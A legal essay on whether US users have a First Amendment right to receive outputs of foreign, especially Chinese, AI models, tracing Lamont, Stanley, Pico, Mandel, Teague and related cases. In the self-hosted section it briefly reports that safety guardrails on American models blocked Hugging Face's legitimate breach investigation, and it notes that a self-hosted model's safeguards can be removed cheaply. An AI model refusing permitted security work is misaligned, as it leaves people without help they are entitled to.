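# Whether US users have a right to receive the outputs of foreign AI systems

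## The legal and technical background

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. Since 1965, courts have read it to protect people who want to receive speech as well as people who speak. That year, in *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, the Supreme Court struck down a law that held back foreign communist mail until the addressee asked for it. Whether the same protection covers the output of foreign AI systems is unsettled. The clearest example is whether Congress may forbid Americans to run a Chinese model on their own computers.

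In July 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly reviving a push to ban leading Chinese models (Tom's Hardware, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*). In November two House committees proposed keeping such models out of federal contract work (Smalley 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). How a court would rule on a ban depends partly on constitutional tests that are decades old and partly on what exactly Congress bans, because "a Chinese model" can mean an app that connects to a server in China or a file on a laptop in the US.

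### What the First Amendment restrains

The First Amendment limits only government, with narrow exceptions. It applies only to state action, which means conduct attributable to government. Statutes are state action, and *Freedom of Speech* (2024), a Congressional Research Service guide for members of Congress and their staff, also counts informal policies of public institutions and single acts such as a prosecution. The amendment usually does not apply when a private company deletes a post or blocks a question, even if the decision is unfair.

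*Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) concerned when a private body counts as a state actor and is therefore bound by the First Amendment. Two producers sued the private non-profit that ran Manhattan's public access television channels, alleging that it had banned them because of their views. The Harvard Law Review's *First Amendment Leading Case* (2019) lists the three ways a private body can become a state actor, which are when the government compels the action being challenged, is entwined with the body in carrying out the body's functions, or has delegated a public function to it. The producers relied on delegation and lost, but compulsion matters more for AI. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court held that the NRA had a plausible claim against a New York official whom it accused of pressing regulated companies to stop doing business with the group.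 A US firm's decision to drop a Chinese model therefore raises no First Amendment issue if the firm acts for its own commercial reasons, but it may well raise one if the firm acts under an official's threat, even if Congress has passed no law.

A court also has to decide whether the government is regulating speech at all. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Court let New York close a bookshop under a general public health law because the law was aimed at activity in the building and the books were incidental. The government could cite *Arcara* to argue that a model ban regulates a piece of software and the risks of running it. A user could respond with *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the Court treated a statute worded to cover conduct as a regulation of speech when applied to the plaintiffs, because the conduct that triggered it was communicating a message.

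If speech is at stake, courts next classify the law by what it targets. A content-based law singles out speech by its subject or message, as did the federal ban on "indecent" commercial telephone messages that the Court struck down in *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989). A viewpoint-based law takes a side within a subject. A ban on chatbot answers about Taiwan would be content-based, and it would also be viewpoint-based if it covered only answers that favour Beijing's claim to the island. Viewpoint-based laws carry a particular risk that government will suppress unpopular ideas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Free Speech*, and the Court has sometimes struck them down without applying any further test. A content-neutral law has a purpose unrelated to what anyone says. The standard example is New York City's limit on music volume at a Central Park bandshell, which the Court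 upheld in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989).

Most content-based laws face strict scrutiny. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive means would work. It rarely succeeds, but Florida did in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), where the Court accepted a rule against judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money as a way to protect confidence in the courts. Content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest and not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Rules about the time, place or manner of speech must also leave people ample other ways to communicate. Governments win more often under this test, but in *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014) the Court applied it to strike down a Massachusetts law that kept people off the sidewalks around abortion clinics.

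The Court recognizes national security as a compelling interest, but that would not guarantee that a ban on Chinese models survives review. As the Congressional Research Service notes, even a weighty interest may still fail if the government has no evidence of a concrete harm, and a government that restricts speech as a precaution must show that the restriction will materially help. Laws that fail either level of scrutiny usually fail on fit, because they restrict too much speech or leave too much of the danger unaddressed.

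A separate objection is that a law imposes a prior restraint, meaning that it forbids speech in advance or requires the speaker to get permission first. Most penalties for speech come afterwards, once the speaker has had a chance to argue in court. Maryland once required cinemas to submit every film to a state board before showing it, and in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Court held that the scheme lacked the necessary safeguards. Judges distrust such schemes because they resemble the licensing of printers in sixteenth- and seventeenth-century England, the abuse that the First Amendment's drafters had in mind. A law requiring Americans to get a federal licence before downloading a foreign model would invite the same comparison. However, the Court allows some licensing for health and safety, and the government would surely describe its scheme in those terms.

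### Models, weights and outputs

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that does arithmetic with them. During training, a computer repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the error. Further training rewards useful answers. To respond to a prompt, the software converts the words into numbers, uses the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The added fragments form the output. Nobody wrote it beforehand, and the file holds no ready-made copy of it. Because the software usually picks fragments partly at random, the same prompt can produce different answers.

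Some developers, including most of the leading Chinese laboratories, have released models with open weights, which anyone can download. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their flagship models private and sell access. Anyone who downloads open weights can copy them like any other file. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new material to change its weights and therefore its answers.

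A model's size limits who can run it. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026), Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at any one step. At half a byte per parameter, the model takes up about 520 gigabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. The same team also experimented with a 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, which would need about 15 gigabytes at the same precision, an amount a good desktop machine can manage. An American who runs a Chinese model at home is therefore probably running a small one. The larger ones are used by companies and universities with powerful hardware, and by people who reach them over the internet.

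### Three routes to a foreign model

The simplest route is the developer's own service, which may be an app, a website or a programming interface for other software. DeepSeek (2026), the best known of the Chinese developers, states in its privacy policy that a company registered in China, Hangzhou DeepSeek, provides and controls its services. Whatever the user types goes to that company. The data travels "immediately and directly" to servers in China, with no local subsidiary in between, according to *DeepSeek and the China data question*, an analysis mainly of European law by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The developer also controls the outputs and can replace the model at any time, add a filter that deletes certain answers or give the model hidden instructions, none of which the user can inspect. A government that wants to close this route can target app stores and payments,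 but a determined user with a VPN, a service that disguises where a connection comes from, could still reach the website.

On the US-hosted route, an American company downloads the published weights, runs them on its own computers and sells access. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, is one such host. Its *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) announced models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai and Alibaba on a single day in February. The Chinese developer is not involved in the exchange, and AWS says that it shares neither users' prompts nor the model's outputs with any model provider. Customers can choose whether AWS keeps their prompts and outputs, according to its *Data retention*, but the company may store or review them in limited circumstances, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. These are a vendor's assurances about its own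 product, but the House committees, which are critical of Chinese models, conceded that user data is much less likely to go directly to China when the model runs in the US, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

Control over the model also moves to the American companies that host it. They decide which version to offer, what filters to add and when to withdraw it, while Moonshot or Alibaba can only publish a new version and wait for hosts to adopt it. Business customers often adapt the weights further. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on US servers, one of which powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and property hosts, according to *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026). A guest who asks that assistant about a refund receives the output of a Chinese model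 they didn't choose and most likely don't know they are using.

In the self-hosted route, which is the one in the opening question, the user downloads the weights and runs them on their own machine, so nobody else needs to see the data. This privacy was part of the attraction for Hugging Face, a US company whose website is the main public library of open models, when it investigated a break-in to its systems in July 2026. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the safety guardrails on leading American models hindered the investigation, which involved sending them real attack code. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events without any sensitive material leaving the company.

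Only the user can change a self-hosted copy. The developer cannot update it, add new censorship or switch it off, but the user can remove the developer's safeguards. For one recent Z.ai model, removing them takes only a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in its joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Tom's Hardware points out that regulators would struggle to see which model a firm is using, because copies of the weights are on many public sites and the firm can run them entirely offline. A company that loads the weights onto rented servers falls somewhere between the US-hosted and self-hosted routes, because it controls the model as fully as a home user does but has to trust the servers' owner with the machine.

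### What "foreign" can mean

A statute against foreign AI would have to define "foreign", which could refer to at least four things. The first is the developer, meaning the organisation that made the model. The second is the owner, which would cover a company incorporated in Delaware with a parent in Shanghai; the 2024 law that required TikTok's sale or closure relied on this kind of foreign control. The third is the server, in which case DeepSeek's app is foreign but the same DeepSeek weights in an Amazon data centre are not. The fourth is training, meaning the origin of the weights, data and methods a model was built from. The most workable definition combines developer and owner, under which a foreign AI system is a model from an organisation based in or controlled from another country, wherever the model runs.

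Even that definition is hard to apply to Composer 2, the main model in the coding tool Cursor. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, is American, and SpaceX bought it in August 2026. Anysphere's researchers built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, a model published by the Chinese company Moonshot, which they chose after comparing several base models on coding knowledge and running speed. They trained it further on a large body of mostly computer code, and then by reinforcement learning, a method in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a good score. The Cursor Research Team state that this last stage updated the full set of parameters. Almost none of the parameters may still have the exact values Moonshot published, but much of the model's ability plainly comes from Moonshot's work. Composer 2 is American if classified by its owner, and both Chinese and American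 if classified by its training. If it is classified by its developer, the answer depends on whether adapting a model counts as developing it. Constantin, citing the committees' findings, reports that the Chinese base became public only after an outside programmer identified it, so users had little chance to form their own view.

Like Composer 2, Tenet is a US product built on a Chinese model. *中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链* (Wu, 2026), a dispatch for China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that the US firm Harvey built Tenet, a legal model, on Moonshot's newer Kimi K3. After about two months of extra training on simulated legal work, Tenet fully completed nearly twice as many general legal tasks as Kimi K3. Xinhua has an obvious interest in showing that American products are built on Chinese technology, but the dispatch draws its details from what the companies have published. It also includes a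 harder case, Inkling, from the US start-up Thinking Machines. Inkling contains no Chinese weights, but its design largely follows one of DeepSeek's, and its makers used example answers generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5, for an early stage of training.

If that much ancestry makes a model Chinese, the test has an awkward result for the people most likely to propose it. The House Homeland Security Committee complains that major Chinese developers copied abilities from American models by collecting their outputs on a large scale. A rule that based nationality on training data would make those Chinese models partly American. A rule that considered only the origin of the weights would avoid this result and still cover Composer 2 and Tenet, along with any product whose maker had adapted and renamed Chinese weights, provided that someone could detect it.

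Two of the four meanings of "foreign" matter much less for the American with a small Qwen model on a desktop computer. The user owns the server, and Alibaba's owners cannot control a copy that is already on someone else's disk. The model is still foreign in who made it and how they trained it, so a law forbidding its use would have to be based on where it came from or what it might output.

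## The right to receive information and the case that established it

In *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, the Supreme Court struck down a statute that applied only to mail from certain foreign countries, and only if officials judged it to be "communist political propaganda". That makes *Lamont* the obvious precedent for anyone challenging a restriction on Chinese AI models. It is unclear how much the case would help them, because the Court decided it on a much narrower ground than the principle for which people usually cite it.

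### The magazine and the reply card

Federal officials began intercepting Nazi propaganda in the mail in 1940 and resumed during the Korean War with communist publications. *Listeners' Rights in the Time of Propaganda* (2025), Xiangnong Wang's history of the case for the Knight First Amendment Institute, shows how loosely they chose what to intercept. They held back a Soviet book called *Chess for Beginners* and in 1955 delayed copies of the London *Economist*. In 1960 a government committee studying the programme could not conclude that delivering the mail would add a significant threat to national security. President Kennedy ended the programme the next year, but Congress passed a law reviving it in 1962.

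As the U.S. Supreme Court described the new scheme, the Post Office routed unsealed mail from the designated countries through 10 or 11 screening points, where customs officials examined it. If they classed an item as communist political propaganda, the Post Office held it and sent the addressee a notice with a reply card. Unless the addressee returned the card within 20 days to request the item, the Post Office would destroy the item and assume that the addressee did not want similar publications either. Sealed letters, subscriptions and mail to universities were exempt. Congress borrowed its definition of propaganda from a 1938 law on foreign agents, and the definition covered almost any attempt to influence Americans' views of a foreign government's policies.

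In July 1963 the Post Office sent Corliss Lamont, a philosopher who published political pamphlets, a notice about an issue of the *Peking Review*, the Chinese government's English-language magazine. The issue included letters between the Chinese and Soviet communist parties and advice on irrigation. Lamont did not subscribe to the magazine and did not know who had sent it. He sued instead of returning the notice's reply card. The Post Office replied that it took the lawsuit as a sign that he wanted such mail, promised to deliver all of it and asked him to drop the case. His lawyer then added a complaint that the government was keeping a list of people who wanted communist propaganda, but a divided trial court dismissed the suit.

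Leif Heilberg, a Danish toolmaker in San Francisco, had sued over a communist tract in Esperanto. At a hearing, a government lawyer handed him the tract, and the government then argued that he had nothing left to sue about. The judges in his case refused to dismiss it and held the statute unconstitutional. The Supreme Court heard the two cases together.

By then the Post Office had recognized that its lists of willing recipients were a legal weakness. In March 1965 it stopped keeping them, ordered its staff to destroy the existing ones and began sending a separate card for every item. Solicitor General Archibald Cox could then tell the justices that the law only delayed delivery by a day or two while the addressee marked a card. The Court therefore had to decide whether even a burden that small was unconstitutional.

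### Douglas's opinion and Brennan's

On 24 May 1965, all eight justices who took part agreed that the statute was unconstitutional. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, this was the first time the Court had struck down a federal statute under the speech and press clauses.

Justice William O. Douglas, writing for the Court, rested the decision on the "narrow ground" that people had to ask the government in writing for their own mail. In his view the government had no power to impose that duty, which was almost certain to deter people. Someone who needed a security clearance, or a teacher without tenure, might fear for their job after sending for literature that federal officials had condemned. Douglas compared the scheme to a requirement that union organisers register before making a speech, which the Court had struck down twenty years earlier. He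 left open whether the statute's definition of propaganda was acceptable and did not question the power of customs officers to inspect foreign material for contraband.

Justice William Brennan joined that opinion but wrote separately to explain where the right came from. Justice Arthur Goldberg joined Brennan's concurrence, and Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed with the result on Brennan's grounds alone. Brennan accepted that the case might have been "troublesome" if Lamont had relied on the Chinese publisher's rights, but Lamont was asserting his own. The First Amendment does not mention access to publications, but Brennan thought the freedom to publish would achieve nothing if willing readers could not receive what was published. He compared that situation to a "barren marketplace of ideas" with sellers but no buyers.

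Brennan, unlike Douglas, also said that the government had to prove a compelling interest to justify the burden and use the least intrusive means of serving it. The government's lawyers had disclaimed any large public interest and relied on two smaller ones. The first was protecting recipients who found the mail offensive, but Brennan replied that they could already ask the Post Office to stop delivering it. The second was ending a subsidy for the propaganda of governments that kept American publications out. Brennan thought that Congress could withdraw a subsidy in ways that did not threaten free speech, and that censorship abroad could never justify copying it at home. Congress might similarly argue today that Americans should not have free access to Chinese AI while Beijing restricts American services, but that argument would fail if courts followed Brennan.

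### What the case decided

On the narrow reading, *Lamont* only forbids the government from making people identify themselves before they can receive something. The legal scholar Robert O'Neil took this view in 1973, writing that the condition was unconstitutional, not the restriction. Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan of the federal appeals court in Washington also took it in *TikTok v. Garland* (2024), confining the case to "an affirmative obligation to out oneself to the government". Reason's *TikTok or Not, Americans Still Have a Right To Receive Communist Propaganda* states the broad principle in its title, but it too describes the holding as concerning the burden of a written request.

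Wang reads *Lamont* broadly, as recognizing that Americans have a right to receive information from abroad, including a hostile government's propaganda. On this reading, the reply card was only the particular burden before the Court. The law review article *Respecting Listeners' Autonomy* likewise treats *Lamont* as the foundational case on access to speech that the state wants to shield people from.

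The choice between these readings affects how far *Lamont* protects users of foreign AI. If Congress required Americans to register with the Commerce Department before downloading a Qwen model, the requirement would closely resemble the reply card, and a user could cite *Lamont* against it on either reading. But if Congress banned the download outright, nobody would have to identify themselves, so *Lamont* would not apply on the narrow reading and the user would need another legal argument.

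Oddly, the narrow reading would put the government on safer ground if it banned the model than if it asked for a form. One defense of that reading is that having to identify yourself is a separate harm, since it exposes you to suspicion and might lose you your job, whereas a ban treats everyone alike. Douglas did worry about this harm to teachers and people with clearances. But he also objected to officials inspecting each item before it could reach the public, and a ban interferes with the flow of ideas more than a card does. Brennan wrote that the government may neither prohibit nor inhibit the exercise of First Amendment freedoms. It seems unlikely, then, that the Court thought Congress could cure the defect by having all the magazines destroyed.

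The broad reading is therefore the better account of *Lamont*, though Douglas's wording gives ample support to a judge who prefers the narrow one. Wang, who admires the case, concedes that Douglas never explained what the narrow ground was meant to exclude. Wang also counts fewer than two dozen Supreme Court cases that cite *Lamont* in a controlling opinion, and notes that the government often seized foreign material at the border in the decades after the decision.

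Even on the broad reading, *Lamont* does not show how a court should weigh the serious security claim that the government would certainly make in defending a ban on Chinese models, because the government made no such claim in that case. A user could cite *Lamont* to argue that the ban restricts a constitutional right, and the government would then have to justify the ban.

### How other cases shaped the right

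The idea of a right to receive was older than *Lamont*. In *Martin v. City of Struthers* (1943), the Court reversed the conviction of a Jehovah's Witness whom an Ohio town had fined $10 for delivering a leaflet to someone's door. Many of the town's steelworkers slept during the day, and the town had banned anyone handing out leaflets from ringing doorbells or knocking. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the freedom to distribute literature "necessarily protects the right to receive it", and that each householder, not the town, should decide whether to open the door. But the person in court was the speaker, and the Court could have ruled for her without mentioning householders, so the remark did not establish that they could have sued on their own.

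*Lamont* filled that gap, and four years later *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) showed that a recipient may have protection that the distributor lacks. Officers searching a man's home for evidence of illegal bookmaking found three reels of film, and Georgia convicted him of possessing obscene material. The Court assumed that the films were obscene, so the First Amendment would not have protected anyone who sold them, but it still reversed the conviction. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that the right to receive information and ideas applies "regardless of their social worth". He added that a state could not ban possession of obscene films because they might lead to crime, just as it could not ban chemistry books because a reader might make moonshine.

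*Stanley* offers less protection than it first appears to for a model on a home computer, even though keeping one is much like keeping a film in a desk drawer. The decision relied heavily on the privacy of the home and left the states broad power over distribution, so a user might be free to keep a model that companies could be barred from supplying. In a footnote, Marshall also declined to address laws against possessing material that the holder has reason to believe could injure the United States or help a foreign nation, citing a provision in the federal espionage law as an example. Government lawyers would surely quote that footnote in a case about Chinese models, though the espionage provision protects defence secrets and the weights Alibaba has published are not secret.

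In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), a woman who took prescription drugs every day and two consumer and labour groups challenged Virginia's ban on pharmacists advertising prescription drug prices. In one part of the state, the price of tetracycline, a common antibiotic, ranged from $1.20 to $9.00. The Court held that the plaintiffs could sue even though no pharmacist had joined them, because First Amendment protection covers the communication, "to its source and to its recipients both".

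Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, thought the customers had no such right if they could learn the prices another way. The majority replied in a footnote that the readers in *Lamont* could have gone abroad for their publications, and that this had not defeated their claim. By the same reasoning, the government could not defeat a user's claim to receive a Chinese model's outputs just by pointing out that an American model gives similar answers, although a court may still consider the alternatives when it decides how heavy the burden is. Justice Harry Blackmun, who wrote the majority opinion, described *Lamont* as upholding citizens' right to receive political publications from abroad, and did not mention the card.

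*Board of Education v. Pico* (1982) contains the fullest explanation of the right, but it has little authority as precedent. A school board in New York State removed nine books from its libraries after describing the books on its list as "anti-American, anti-Christian, anti-Sem[i]tic, and just plain filthy". Students sued, and five justices agreed that the case should go to trial. Brennan's opinion gave two reasons for a right to receive ideas. The right follows from the sender's right to send them and, more importantly in his view, people need ideas from others to make meaningful use of their own rights to speak, publish and take part in politics.

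Only Marshall and Justice John Paul Stevens joined Brennan in that part of the opinion, so it had three votes out of nine and is not binding law. Blackmun supported most of the rest but declined to join the passage on the right to receive, and Justice Byron White saw no need to discuss the constitutional question before a trial. Brennan's argument is also slightly muddled. His first reason depends on the sender's rights, but he supported it by quoting his own line about buyers and sellers, which he had written in *Lamont* for a claim that did not depend on those rights.

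### What a listener can and cannot demand

People use the phrase "right to receive information" for three claims. The most modest is that the government must not stop a willing listener from receiving what someone else is willing to provide. The other two differ from it in what the listener must show or in what the listener gets.

One version makes the listener's right derivative, so it exists only if the speaker has a right to speak. Rehnquist argued for this version in *Pico*. No author has a constitutional right to a place on a school library's shelves, and he could not see how students could have a right to receive what nobody had a right to put there. An independent right belongs to the listener even if the speaker has no rights, but there must still be a willing speaker. In the pharmacy case, both sides had agreed that some Virginia pharmacies would advertise their prices if the law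 allowed it. If every pharmacist had preferred not to, the customers would have had no case, because the state would not have been keeping the prices from them.

Courts have mostly rejected the third claim, that somebody must supply the information. In *Houchins v. KQED* (1978), a public broadcaster in San Francisco wanted to inspect a county jail after a suicide there, and the sheriff refused. KQED won an order for access in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court reversed it by four votes to three, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Houchins v. KQED*. The U.S. Supreme Court's official summary says that three of the four justices in the majority concluded that the Constitution provides no right of access to government information or to sources of information that the government controls. Campaigners have long spoken of a public "right to know", but the Knight First Amendment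 Institute's *Do Americans Have a Right to Know About the World* observes that this idea has been hard to turn into anything a court can enforce.

The limit applies even more strongly to private companies, because the First Amendment does not bind them. If Moonshot stops publishing its weights, an American who relied on them has no constitutional claim.

*Pico* also shows why the government's role matters. Chief Justice Warren Burger objected that the students wanted the government to act as a courier for other people's ideas, when they could find the same books in shops and public libraries. Yet Rehnquist readily accepted that a town council could not have stopped private booksellers from selling them. On that view, the government has more freedom to choose its own tools than to restrict everyone else's. A rule about which models federal contractors may use in their government work, such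 as the one the House committees proposed in November, is therefore easier to defend than a rule about what private citizens may run at home.

### A speaker with no rights of its own

The *Peking Review* is a good test of whether the listener's right is independent or derives from the speaker's, because its publisher, a foreign government agency in Beijing, probably had no First Amendment rights. In a memo that Wang found in Douglas's papers, Goldberg recalled an argument from the Court's private conference that a sender abroad has no constitutional rights to assert, and suggested making clear in the opinion whose right was at stake. Douglas changed the phrase "the exercise of a First Amendment right" in his draft to refer to the addressee's rights.

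The easiest explanation for Lamont's victory is that his right to receive the magazine was independent of the publisher's right to send it. If his right had derived entirely from the publisher's, and the publisher had none, he should have lost.

Someone who believes that the right is derivative can still explain the result in *Lamont* by reading the case narrowly, as a ruling about the reply card. Requiring people to declare an interest in communist literature harms them, whoever sent it, so the sender's rights do not matter. The dispute over how to read *Lamont* is therefore also the dispute over whether the right is derivative. A judge who holds that *Lamont* protects the receipt of foreign propaganda as such has to accept that the listener's right stands on its own.

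The later cases tend to support an independent right but don't settle the question. *Stanley* protected a man's possession of films that nobody had a right to sell him, but the decision rested partly on the privacy of his home. The pharmacy case is ambiguous, since Blackmun wrote both that the right to receive advertising is "reciprocal" to the right to advertise, which sounds derivative, and that listeners have an "independent right". In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the Court acknowledged American professors' interest in hearing a Belgian Marxist in person but let the government keep him out. None of the cases that listeners won involved a flat government ban on receiving something from a foreign state.

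For AI, the dispute matters most when Americans use a Chinese company's service directly. DeepSeek is willing to answer Americans who use its app, but as a foreign company operating from China it may have no First Amendment rights. If it has none, its users have a right to receive its answers only if that right is independent of the speaker's. AWS offers the same model from an American data centre, and American sites such as Hugging Face distribute the weights. These companies have First Amendment rights of their own, as an American bookshop does when it sells a book from Beijing. If supplying a model counts as speech, their customers could rely even on a right that derives from the supplier's.

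## Limits on the right at the border and in trade law

DeepSeek has no First Amendment rights that its American users could rely on. The U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to three in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2020) that foreign organisations operating abroad have no such rights. Congress had paid groups to fight HIV/AIDS overseas on condition that they adopt a policy opposing prostitution. American groups that wanted to stay neutral won an exemption in 2013, then asked the Court to extend it to their foreign affiliates. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that foreign citizens outside US territory have no constitutional rights, and that a separately incorporated organisation has only its own rights, however close its ties to an American one.

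Justice Stephen Breyer warned in dissent that the decision would hamper Americans who speak to audiences abroad through affiliates and would weaken the marketplace of ideas (Howe 2020, *Opinion analysis*). The majority did not discuss Americans who want to hear from a foreign organisation, so the decision does not take away any of their rights. But it means DeepSeek's users can rely only on their own independent right, and Americans who made that kind of claim lost in the main border and trade cases.

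### Travel and visas

Three weeks before *Lamont*, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965) against Louis Zemel, an American who wanted to visit Cuba. After the US broke off relations with Cuba in January 1961, the State Department required a special endorsement on any passport used to go there. Zemel asked for one to satisfy his curiosity and become "a better informed citizen". The department refused, because it granted endorsements mainly to people such as journalists and those with established business in Cuba.

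Chief Justice Earl Warren agreed that the refusal made the flow of information about Cuba "less than wholly free", but held, for a majority of six, that it involved no First Amendment right because it was "an inhibition of action". He reasoned that people could describe almost any limit on action as a limit on gathering information, such as a ban on entering the White House uninvited. Zemel's remaining claim was his right to travel, which the government may restrict if it has sufficient reason. Warren found the danger of international incidents sufficient, noting that the Cuban missile crisis had come less than two months before Zemel sued.

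Government lawyers could argue that downloading and running a model is also action. But DeepSeek's users want to receive what a willing source sends them, whereas Zemel wanted to visit Cuba and see it for himself, and nobody there was trying to send him anything. The Court recognized that difference seven years later in Kleindienst v. Mandel, a case about a visa.

Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist writer and editor, visited the US in 1962 and 1968. Both times, apparently without his knowledge, officials waived a law that excluded people who advocated the doctrines of world communism. In 1969 he accepted an invitation to a conference at Stanford, and other universities also invited him. The State Department recommended another waiver, but immigration officials, acting for the Attorney General, refused because Mandel had gone beyond the stated purposes of his 1968 trip. He had given extra talks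 and spoken at a New York reception where, later that evening, people auctioned French students' posters to pay for the students' legal defence. Mandel gave one of his 1969 talks by transatlantic telephone. He and eight American professors sued.

In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected two arguments that the government would probably repeat in an AI case. The government first argued that it had restricted only the action of entering the country. Justice Harry Blackmun replied that the *Lamont* statute, too, had on its face dealt only with the physical entry of mail. The government also argued that the professors could read Mandel's books or hear him by tape or telephone. Blackmun thought this overlooked the particular value of face-to-face debate and questioning, and he was unwilling to hold that the alternatives extinguished the professors' interest. A chatbot's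 users could make a similar argument, since they can question a model and follow up, which they cannot do with a published sample of its outputs.

The professors lost anyway, by six votes to three, because Congress has almost complete power over the admission of foreigners. If the executive refuses a waiver for a reason that is "facially legitimate and bona fide", courts will not examine the reason further or weigh it against the listeners' interests. The reason given in the letter about the 1968 trip met this test, even though the government had chosen not to rely on that reason in court. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, could not see where the standard came from, because the government normally needs a compelling interest to restrict First Amendment rights.

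Blackmun worried that any other rule would require judges to weigh the size of audiences and the merit of speakers' ideas, since almost every excluded foreigner has someone who wants to hear them. The figures in his footnote make this concern less serious. From 1967 to 1971 the Attorney General denied only 43 of the 25,440 waiver applications that officials had recommended, although the count omits those they never recommended.

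If a court applied *Mandel*'s test to a ban on Chinese models, the government would almost certainly win. But the test comes from the power to exclude people from the country, and a ban on model weights would not exclude any person. An answer from DeepSeek's server is more like Mandel's telephone call, which the government did not stop and cited as a reason his absence did little harm.

### Licences and labels

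The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, decided a case closer to AI in *Teague v. Regional Commissioner of Customs* (1968), which concerned publications. Customs officers had detained packages from North Vietnam and mainland China and told the addressees, who included anti-war groups, that they needed a Treasury licence. The Treasury would license a publication if it was a gift, or if the buyer paid into a blocked account from which the seller could not draw. Universities and libraries could pay normally. The addressees argued that the delay and record-keeping burdened their right to receive the material.

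The appeals court agreed that the rules limited the availability of foreign publications, but it applied an early form of intermediate scrutiny from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a draft-card-burning case. Under that test, the government may incidentally restrict speech if it has an important purpose unrelated to suppressing expression and restricts no more than is essential. The court held that keeping dollars from hostile countries during the Vietnam War was such a purpose. Officials treated all publications from those countries alike, and the trial court had found that a licence typically took about ten days. One plaintiff had waited eight weeks, but the trial court attributed the delay to the lawsuit and her own slowness. The appeals court declined to follow *Lamont* because the government there had conceded that it had no compelling interest.

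In April 1969, the Supreme Court declined to review the decision in *Teague v. Regional Commissioner of Customs, Region II*. Justice Hugo Black, joined by Justice William O. Douglas, dissented, writing that the ruling "may well be inconsistent" with *Lamont*. His doubt seems justified, because applying for a licence tells the government what the applicant wants to read, much as returning the reply card did in *Lamont*.

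*Teague* is still the most useful of these cases to a government defending restrictions on AI, because the court let the government use trade controls to hold back the publications themselves. The government could argue that a ban on DeepSeek's app is meant to keep Americans' data out of China and affects access to the app's answers only incidentally. That argument is weaker for open weights, which users can run without sending anything to China and can usually download free. A flat ban would also lack the exceptions that helped the Treasury. If officials justified the ban by citing propaganda in the outputs, they could hardly claim that its purpose was unrelated to expression.

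The U.S. Supreme Court case *Meese v. Keene* (1987) concerned three films about nuclear war and acid rain from Canada's National Film Board. The government had not withheld the films, but the Justice Department had classified them as "political propaganda" under the 1938 law on foreign agents, which required the distributor to label them and report on their circulation. Barry Keene, a California state senator who wanted to show the films, produced a poll in which 49.1% of respondents were less inclined to vote for a candidate who showed films with that classification.

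The Court accepted that the threat to Keene's reputation entitled him to sue, but held by five votes to three that the term "propaganda" did not violate the First Amendment. Justice John Paul Stevens applied neither level of scrutiny because he found no burden on speech. He reasoned that the law defined propaganda neutrally enough to include accurate material, that the label did not use the word, and that Keene could tell audiences whatever he liked about the films. He distinguished *Lamont* because the "offending element" in that case was the physical detention of the mail.

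That remark could help users of Chinese models fight a ban, since a ban also withholds the material. It also supports the broad reading of *Lamont*, although Stevens mentioned the reply card in the same passage. If the government only required companies to disclose that a product, such as Airbnb's assistant, runs on a Chinese model, the result in *Keene* would help the government. But the Court ruled only on the name that Congress had given the material, not on the disclosure requirements. The law now uses the milder term "informational materials", as the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* shows.

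### Whether the border should matter

Krotoszynski's *Transborder Speech* (2018) argues that courts let the government use "the accident of geography" to justify censorship they would not allow at home, and that the Supreme Court has never fully explained why. In recent decades the Court has protected violent video games, depictions of animal cruelty and lies about military honours, while speech that crosses a border has lost some of the modest protection it had in the 1960s. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Court reasoned that the value of political speech to its audience does not depend on who the speaker is. Krotoszynski concludes that this value cannot depend on where the speech comes from either. Joseph Thai's *The Right to Receive Foreign Speech* (2018) also argues for strong protection of Americans' access to speech from abroad.

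The case for deference is that judges are badly placed to second-guess predictions about foreign threats. Warren observed in *Zemel* that international relations are "changeable and explosive" and that the executive has information it cannot quickly share with Congress. It cannot quickly share that information with a court either. Few judges could confidently assess what Chinese intelligence might do with Americans' prompts, and a mistake might be irreversible. The Court deferred to such predictions in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* when it let Congress ban Americans from teaching Kurdish militants peaceful ways to resolve disputes.

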